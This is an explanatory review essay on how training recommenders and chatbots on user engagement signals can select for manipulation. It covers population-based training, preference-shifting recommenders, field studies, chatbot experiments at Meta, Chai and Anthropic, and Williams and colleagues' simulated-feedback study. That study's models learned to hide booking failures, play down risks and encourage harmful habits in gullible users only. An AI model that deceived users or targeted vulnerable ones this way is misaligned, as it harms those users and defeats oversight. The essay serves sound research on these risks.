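Whatever happened on the last move, defecting gives half a point more reward now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A learner that cooperates with probability *p* on every move averages (*p* − 1)/2 per move, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learner on its immediate reward alone. It passes the test if it defects, because cooperation represents giving up some reward now to change the situation later.

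Ordinary training passed almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly changes the learners' settings. With a large population, the learners often cooperated, although the reward had not changed.

This happens because the outer loop compares whole learners rather than single moves. A learner that happens to cooperate frequently will usually have cooperated on its previous move, so it tends to be in a better position when the outer loop scores it. The outer loop copies that learner, so cooperation spreads even though each learner's own training pushes it toward defection. A second test, in which a worse prediction now made a later one easier, gave the same result.

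The incentive can also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, failed the test in three of five runs without one. Its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

A release gate that compares candidate models over a week of live use is also an outer loop, though it involves far fewer selection decisions than population-based training. So a developer who rewards only the next reply can't be sure that the whole process doesn't select for longer-term effects.

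Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. By the end, the readership typically consisted of a single type of reader. Population-based training increased these changes only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate recommenders changed their readers less with it than without it. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that population-based training can speed them up.

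Their remedy is context swapping, which regularly moves the learners between several copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favors the first. On a real platform, this would mean regularly moving users between candidate models, so that no model got credit for users it had changed.

Swapping reduced cooperation in the unit tests almost to its original level, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, and the paper offers no tested replacement.

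### Recommenders that plan ahead

Some platforms use reinforcement learning to train recommenders directly for long-term engagement. The incentive to change users is then no longer hidden, because the training objective includes the later clicks that such changes produce.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a recommender system. It represents a user's preferences as a direction on a circle of content types. Users gradually adjust their preferences to suit the content they expect to see. Users whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

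The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved almost everyone to the same part of the circle. One trained only for the next choice had a weaker version of the same effect. Carroll and colleagues compared these changes with the preferences users had at the start and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained new recommenders that also received credit for showing items users would have liked under both sets of preferences. The table gives total scores over a simulated session.

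| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with the added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by users' original preferences. The added terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, to 8% below that of the recommender that considered only the next choice. The long-term recommender also changed its users the most, and a company that measured only engagement would have released it.

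Companies can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from logged choices. Measured by users' initial preferences, a long-term recommender trained on this model still scored 5.61 with the added terms, compared with −1.24 without them.

Carroll and colleagues designed the experiment's simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that it may not be in every real setting. The method also penalizes every departure from the reference points, even a harmless one, so the added terms would count against a recommendation that led someone to discover jazz.

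Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering without judging which changes to users' preferences are good. They compare a recommender with the same one trained in an imagined world where its choices do not affect users' later preferences. If the real recommender ever makes a different choice from the imagined one, it exploits user tampering. The definition refers only to what the system does, so it applies whether or not the system represents its users' opinions.

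Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on experiments in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

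With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to shift centrists, because their preferences would not have moved. It used the same strategy on kinds of users absent from its training.

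The strategy increases total clicks because the early losses are small. Suppose the right-wing articles raise a user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing about eight right-wing articles loses about two clicks, but the last 15 articles then get about five more clicks than they would have otherwise.

However, a much simpler recommender earned about as much reward. It chose at random for the first ten suggestions and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore gained the trained system little, yet the researchers got the same strategy every time they repeated the training. A developer who looked only at the reward would not notice the difference, which is worrying. The result also suggests a safeguard, since a company that knew to look could choose the simpler system and lose almost no reward.

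### What field studies find

These simulations assume that recommendations change people. Studies of real platforms have mostly tested whether recommendations change people's politics, and have found small effects or none.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to test a common worry that YouTube's suggestions led viewers step by step to extreme videos. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right channels, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule, such as always taking the top suggestion beside the current video.

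On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. Suggestions did not become more extreme as the session went on. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

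This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, at least after the company changed it in 2019, did not push people toward the extremes faster than they went by themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether the recommender changes people, because an automated account has no opinions to change. The real viewing histories came from people who had been using YouTube's recommendations, so they don't show what those people would have watched without the recommendations. The study measured partisanship, so a recommender that kept people watching moderate videos for twice as long would have looked harmless.

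Experiments on people address part of this gap. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested such recommendations in naturalistic experiments on YouTube and reached the conclusion in their title. A 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, discussed by Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after it began. Readers in the Twitter study felt worse about their opponents, but they answered just after reading each tweet, so the feeling may not have lasted.

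Short studies can miss slow change. If a feed moved people's attitudes by a hundredth of a standard deviation a month, the change after three months would be 0.03 standard deviations, which most experiments would miss. At the same rate, it would reach 0.6 after five years. But a null result over three months is not evidence that such a slow change exists. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that studies following YouTube viewers for many months found no average rise in their consumption of radical content, though these studies could not observe what people would have watched without recommendations.

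A stronger version of the reply is that ranking also changes what people post. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people learn to write more of them, and those posts then appear in everyone's feed. An experiment that assigns some users to a different ranking can't detect this, because both groups' feeds draw on the same supply of posts. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison has this weakness. A chronological feed in 2023 contained posts by people who had spent years learning what Twitter's ranking rewarded.

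The field studies are therefore evidence against the claim that recommenders quickly change people's political views. They provide much less evidence about engagement. In Twitter's internal tests, engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, as intended.

### From choosing items to writing replies

Platforms usually train recommenders to predict engagement, so they select for it, as expected. Most general-purpose chatbots instead learn from a mixture of ratings, human judgments and tests of correctness. The Twitter result applies to them only as far as a developer's user signals behave like clicks. The number of further messages a user sends is much like a click. A thumbs-up is less like one because it asks for an opinion, but people usually give it as quickly as they would click on a post.

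The larger difference is that a recommender chooses among existing items, while a chat model writes its own replies. A video platform can recommend cliffhanger videos only if someone makes them, and the supply changes slowly as creators notice what the ranking rewards. Once training has made teasers more likely, a chat model can add one to an answer about any subject, and it can combine habits in ways that no earlier reply did. The change in supply that short experiments on feeds can't detect could therefore happen within one retraining round.

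This also weakens the remedy that worked best in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. New videos help because a platform can limit how often it shows any one of them. A teaser is a way of ending a reply, so it can appear in conversations on many different subjects, and new topics do not make it less frequent. A developer would have to track teasers directly and limit how often they occur.

Recommenders also tailor their choices to each user, so a person who ignores cliffhangers may see fewer of them. A chatbot can adapt to instructions or to what it remembers about a user, but companies' main retraining process usually produces one model for a very large number of people. If some users respond to a habit and the model learns it from them, everyone else gets the habit too. Chaney and colleagues found a similar sameness, but in what users choose rather than in the replies they receive.

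Other differences make the problem easier to avoid in chatbots. Someone scrolling through a feed has not asked for anything in particular, so the platform must rely mostly on behavior. A chatbot user usually states a request and often complains when the reply falls short. Developers can check the reply against the request, which makes it easier to tell a useful answer from one that merely got a response. Hidden incentives may also matter less when training covers only one reply at a time and new releases are infrequent, although the unit tests show that these limits do not guarantee this.

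Chatbots are harder to study than ranked feeds in one respect, because they have no simple baseline. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows roughly what people would see without ranking. Possible replies to a question have no chronological order, so measuring the effect of user signals on a chat model requires a second model that had the same training without those signals. Usually only the company that trained the first model can make the second.

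## Chat models trained on signals from real users

A few teams with access to a chatbot's users or logs have compared a model shaped by user signals with the same model without those signals. These comparisons test the second and third premises, that users' reactions favor engagement-seeking replies and that a model learns such replies from those reactions. Most of the chatbots studied offer companionship or entertainment, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that people use mainly for work.

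### Choosing replies that people answer

A developer can use a log without retraining the chat model at all. The developer trains a classifier on the log to predict a user signal, has the chat model write several candidate replies, and sends the user the one with the highest score. This method, re-ranking, can change a chatbot's behavior a good deal. If 10% of the model's replies end in a hook and the classifier always favors hooks, the share of sent replies with a hook is the chance that at least one of *N* candidates has one:

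1 − 0.9^*N*

That is 34% with four candidates and 88% with twenty. Real classifiers are less consistent, so their effect is smaller.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, re-ranked replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had deployed online. The log of its conversations contained 3.1 million BlenderBot replies and as many user messages. The researchers trained one classifier to predict whether the user would answer a reply. Others predicted whether the answer would be long, positive or joyful. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the picks with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, and GPT-3.5 labeled 200 replies per method for traits such as unfriendliness. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

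| Reply chosen for | Crowdworkers preferred it / the ordinary reply | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary reply) | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| Its probability under the chat model, with no user signal | 30% / 27% | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| Any answer from the user | 32% / 33% | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | 43% / 31% | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
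| An answer of 5 words or more | 36% / 31% | 56% | 19% | 9.5% |
| The same, and not negative | 37.5% / 29% | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| The same, and positive | 38% / 31.5% | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
| The same, and joyful | 36.5% / 27% | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Replies chosen because the user was likely to answer them were more often controversial and unfriendly than ordinary ones, and crowdworkers didn't prefer them. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking users is one way to get them to reply. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the results. But a chatbot that avoids controversy could be worse company for someone who wants to talk about an injustice or a bad day.

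With only 200 replies per method, some of these differences are uncertain. Chance would produce a rise in controversial replies as large as the one seen here, from 34 to 49, only about 6% of the time. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could easily be due to chance. The drop in controversial replies under the joy signal is more certain.

Most of the increase in the column on seeking information has a cause other than training on engagement. When the researchers chose the candidate that the chat model itself rated most probable, 43% of replies sought information, compared with 47.5% when they chose the candidate most likely to get an answer. The share was well above that, at 56% and 60%, with two of the signals that required an answer of at least five words. Off-topic questions also rose from 3% of replies to 8% with both of these signals, and Pang and colleagues think the model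 may have asked them to keep the user engaged.

The study's length signals mostly concern the next message, though it is often a reference point for training on conversation length. The researchers also tried to predict how many messages would follow a reply, but they dropped that signal because their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They never sent the chosen replies to users, so the study shows which traits a classifier picks up from a log of answered and unanswered replies, but not whether those traits make real conversations longer.

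### Staying longer and coming back

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to make Chai's chatbot more engaging. Chai is one of the companion apps whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues audited. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. A much smaller reward model, trained on millions of logged replies, then chose among candidate replies, usually four. The company ran A/B tests with live users to compare this system with the same chatbot without the reward model.

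The paper reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but these figures come from different tests. The most informative test ran for 30 days and compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to using no reward model.

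| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Replies users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Choosing replies that users would accept hardly changed conversation length but raised retention twice as much as that model did. The two parts of engagement, staying longer and coming back, therefore respond to different signals. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiments, clingy replies also kept people in the conversation but made them want to quit the app. A company that counts returning users therefore selects for different behavior than one that counts messages, and at Chai, counting returning users partly selected for fewer bad replies.

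Star ratings gave a similar result. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding excellent ones. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the top rating was also a weak sign that a reply was unusually good.

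It is hard to tell from these results whether Chai's longer conversations were engagement-seeking in the sense defined earlier. Users regenerated fewer replies in all three groups, which suggests the replies had improved. But Irvine and colleagues do not describe what the chosen replies had in common, and they did not ask users whether the extra time was worth it. Pang and colleagues examined the text but, unlike Irvine and colleagues, did not follow live users.

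Each tenfold increase in logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% at 24 million replies and was still growing. Making the reward model ten times larger added only five points. Speed also mattered, as it did on compar:IA. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. The paper has placeholders where some results should be, and it gives only relative changes. For example, if 10% of users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% increase would mean 13%.

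Pang's and Irvine's teams both left repeated retraining to later work. Irvine and colleagues propose a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately train the chat model and the reward model on the latest conversations. The replies in those conversations would already have been selected by the reward model. A chat model trained to imitate them would produce similar replies even without that selection, and the reward model could then select the most engaging of these. Ferbach and colleagues analyzed the same cycle, but with users selecting the replies instead of a reward model.

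### Hearts and goodbyes

Training on some user signals makes a model more likely to end conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on heart reactions to replies from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it in reinforcement learning alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the model, which differed only in the weight given to hearts, on at least a million live prompts each.

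| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question such as "How can I help you further?" The version with the highest weight sometimes closed conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The version with the lower weight answered one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. This happened because people tend to give a heart as they leave. In the log, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one.

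Here a user signal selected against closing questions, the opposite of what the second premise would predict. The model did not necessarily become more useful, since its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and answering a greeting with a goodbye is unhelpful. Han and colleagues do not report whether conversations became shorter or whether fewer people returned. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may have most liked the model's more cheerful tone.

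The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who give hearts may return because they already like the product, in which case a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily bring more users back. Training on a signal chosen because it predicts return visits could even produce a model that says goodbye too early.

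Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A company could therefore reject models likely to receive fewer hearts before any user saw them. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score mostly measures positive tone.

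### Eight releases that aimed at engagement

None of these experiments covers more than one round. The longest published series is from Nie and colleagues, who trained 15 versions of Meta's character model, mainly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging.

The continuation signal depends only on whether another message arrives within ten minutes, so it counts a user who returns an hour later as having stopped and a user who immediately objects to the reply as having continued. The team kept this signal and the thumbs-up because, in a small study, both mostly favored the same versions as the annotators' reward model. This is weak evidence that the signals track quality, since the annotators were judging engagement too.

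Even these two signals were too easy to exploit for reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the thumbs-up classifier favored wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up came mostly at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. This is the same bias that taught Han's model to say goodbye.
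- Ratings were more favorable for some uses than others, so a classifier could score the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of the reply.
- Classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

That is why the team used them only to choose training examples. The paper does not report an A/B test of the same model with and without the continuation signal, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of the rise in engagement came from that signal.

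The table shows the eight versions deployed after the public launch. Roughly, breadth is how regularly people use the product, and depth is how much they use it when they do. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user traffic | Preferred on internal chats |
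|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
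| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Four of the eight versions clearly raised both depth and breadth. If the changes compounded, depth would have risen by about 74% and breadth by about 21% over the whole series. These figures are a rough upper estimate of the models' effect, because new features also contributed. The ninth version introduced pictures on request, a feature that raised breadth by 1.7%, the same increase as for the whole release. The tenth could send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues identify as its main source of new engagement. They also caution that model updates do not account for all the growth in engagement over the period.

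The team's figures support a warning based on the gap between a version's two win rates better than the 65% warning level the team adopted after the twelfth version failed. Versions 11 and 14 also passed 65% on user traffic, and both did well with live users. The twelfth version stood out for the gap between its win rates, which suggests that training had produced replies that scored well only on conversations like those the reward model had learned from. Either rule is tentative because there was only one failure.

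In one A/B test, the team trained the same model twice with reinforcement learning, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the latest conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Conversations with the latest version were therefore more useful for raising engagement, at least when the reward already favored it. This partly supports the fourth premise, because each release supplies the conversations that make the next round of training more effective. The test does not show what effect training on the same conversations would have without an engagement reward.

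### Accidents in style and sampling

Two of Nie and colleagues' findings apply even to a company that does not want engagement. One is about sampling prompts for training. Developers often train on the prompts a model handles worst, and they commonly identify these by picking the prompts whose replies get the lowest average reward. At Meta, this method gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their proper share, because the reward model gave replies in long conversations lower scores regardless of quality. The team switched to picking prompts on which the scores of the model's replies varied most. A developer who didn't notice the overrepresentation could fill a training set with companionship chats while trying only to fix the model's weaknesses.

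The team also found that hiding a habit from the reward model was not enough to stop it from spreading. To keep reinforcement learning from favoring emojis, they removed them from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that a chat model copies the style of earlier replies in the conversation it is continuing, so it can pick up a habit from logged conversations and make it more common even when the habit is removed from the reward model's input. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, which emojis accompany. The team began cleaning the logged conversations as well.

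If closing questions follow the same pattern as emojis, training on a log full of them could make a model ask more of them, even when the way a reply ends doesn't affect its reward model score. Nobody has reported testing this. Emojis are easy to count and remove, but a program that removed closing questions from a log would also remove useful ones.

Other side effects were easier to spot. At one point 4.1% of replies contained "OMG", 3.3% "LOL" and 3.2% "mind blown", and cleaning the training data cut such repetition by 60% in live traffic. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. Nie and colleagues also describe a surge in emojis around the twelfth version, although their own figures show emojis in 16.7% of that version's replies, compared with 20.2% for the tenth. They argue that such excesses disappeared within a few versions because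 the team was watching for them. That is a reason for optimism about the fifth premise's missing counterweight, but only for habits that someone chooses to measure. The team tracked emojis, lists, refusals and preachiness, but its published metrics do not include closing questions or teasers.

### What people rate highly before they regret it

Ratings on a general-purpose assistant raise a different problem, because people may approve of a reply that later harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In one common pattern, people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message, repeating this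 over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so more generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it.

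Ratings looked different once harm had become visible in the conversation. The share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgments in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. It stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. A thumbs rating therefore penalizes harm that the user has noticed by the time they rate. For example, someone who asks for help with a breakup message will usually rate the draft before seeing how the other person takes it.

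This supports the second premise for ratings, but only indirectly. Users can hand a decision to a chatbot without being drawn into a longer conversation, and Sharma and colleagues did not compare the lengths of these conversations with others. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Users who leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are also a small and unrepresentative group.

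The researchers then tested whether a reward model passes this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model shared users' apparent preference. This result bears on the fifth premise because it suggests that a broader reward can avoid favoring disempowering replies as raw user ratings would, although this one did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

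In the same data, disempowering patterns became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The trend resembles accumulation over retraining rounds, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to training. The rise unfolded over months instead of jumping at the release, and users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users may also have complained about mistakes less often, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

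### The missing experiment

Composer, Cursor's programming model, is closer to being continuously retrained on user reactions than any of these chatbots. In A/B tests reported by Jackson and colleagues, retraining increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. Repeated training on user signals can therefore improve a product when the signals closely reflect what users want from it. But Jackson and colleagues do not report conversation length, and Composer's reward, like Meta's, came from people's judgments or reactions.

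In the simplest case of concern, a company trains a model to imitate its conversation logs without any reward, releases it, and repeats the process. A brief search found no published experiment that does this with a chat model over several rounds and measures conversation length. The length-weighting model predicts that hooks would spread if long conversations counted for more, while Hardt's analysis predicts no steady change if every reply counted equally. An experiment could test both predictions by training one series of models on logs weighted by length and another on logs that count each conversation's opening reply once. Adding independent data in a third series would show how much is needed to stop hooks from spreading.

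Such an experiment needs several rounds mainly because the first round has so little effect on conversation length. In the earlier example, one round raises the average conversation from 4.2 turns to about 4.3. If conversation lengths have a standard deviation of four turns, an experimenter would need roughly 34,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. After six rounds the average is 5.1 turns, and about 300 conversations with each model would be enough. Counting hooks takes much less data, since around 900 replies from each model would be enough to detect the first round's increase from 10% to 14%. A company that tracked only conversation length in a small A/B test would probably detect no change in the early rounds, when the habit is easiest to reverse.

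## Manipulation learned from simulated user feedback

Researchers outside AI companies can most easily retrain a chatbot on users' reactions by having another language model simulate the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this over repeated rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarding the chatbot for the simulated users' approval. The chatbot learned to lie to users and encourage harmful habits. The study is relevant to the third premise, that a model learns what biased user signals favor, and to the fourth, that the effect accumulates.

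### The training loop

Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, it took part in thousands of simulated conversations. A rater model (another copy of Llama, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting) took the user's point of view and scored each reply from 1 to 10. For a finer score than a whole number, the researchers used the probability P(*k*) that the rater gave to each possible score *k*:

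rating = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations then counted as thumbs-up, the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the rest were discarded. The chatbot learned from these labels through Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the thumbs ratings companies collect. The updated model produced the next round's conversations, and the loop continued until ratings stopped rising.

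This selects strongly for highly rated behavior. If 1% of conversations contain a behavior that always earns top ratings, all of those conversations land in the top sixteenth and make up 16% of the examples the model learns to imitate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for four settings. The table shows simulated users' average ratings before and after training in each setting, when harmful replies could win over every user.

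| Setting | Situation | Replies per conversation | Rating before | Rating after | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide the failure |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about doing something risky | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 | To play down the risks |
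| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political leaning | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree, however extreme the view |

GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the replies were, except in action advice, where the researchers counted how often the simulated user took the risky step. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, an organ-transplant patient asked about skipping a day of anti-rejection medication, and the trained model replied that one missed dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference.

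Some of these habits spread to tasks the models weren't trained on. The model trained on action advice also lied about bookings, which earned it an average rating of 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The model trained on political questions did no better at bookings than the original. Harmful feedback in one part of a product can therefore affect another part, but it doesn't always.

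Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that harmful replies would get high ratings. In therapy talk, they told the rater that the user wanted approval for the harmful plan. In booking assistance, the tool consistently failed, and they told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. In action advice, users who took the risky step enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic, but they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They also note that the outcome wasn't certain, because the original model behaved well in most settings and KTO could discover harmful replies only through random variation in what the model wrote. The experiment shows that a few rounds of feedback can overcome safety training when what users approve of conflicts with what benefits them, but not how often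 that conflict occurs for real users.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than get permission to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Some users, whom they call gameable, gave high ratings to replies that validated a harmful wish, while the others preferred replies that helped them resist it. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on its advice.

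Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating everyone else normally. The researchers gave it two profiles of a bad-tempered restaurant owner, identical except for his character traits. It offered to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version to yell at his staff and family more often.

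| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

A model that encouraged everyone's worst impulses would fail with most people, as the rating of 1.4 shows. The model trained on the mixed population did better than the original with both groups. Gameable users rated it 6.5, compared with 8.6 for a model trained on them alone, which suggests that it catered to them less fully.

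A company that watched only average ratings would probably miss this. In a population with 2% gameable users, the average rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and those users contribute just 0.04 points of the increase. In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the research team argues that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. If so, a large volume of conversations offers a company little protection, since even 0.1% of a million rated conversations is a thousand examples.

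The cue that identifies these users can be arbitrary. In follow-up runs where half of the users were gameable, the team replaced the personality traits with favorite colors, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another run, there were no profiles and both groups started with the same messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. With these weaker cues, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and also in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded the harm.

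### What standard tests detected

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests or rejects an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a piece of work shifts when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the test counts the sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

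| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
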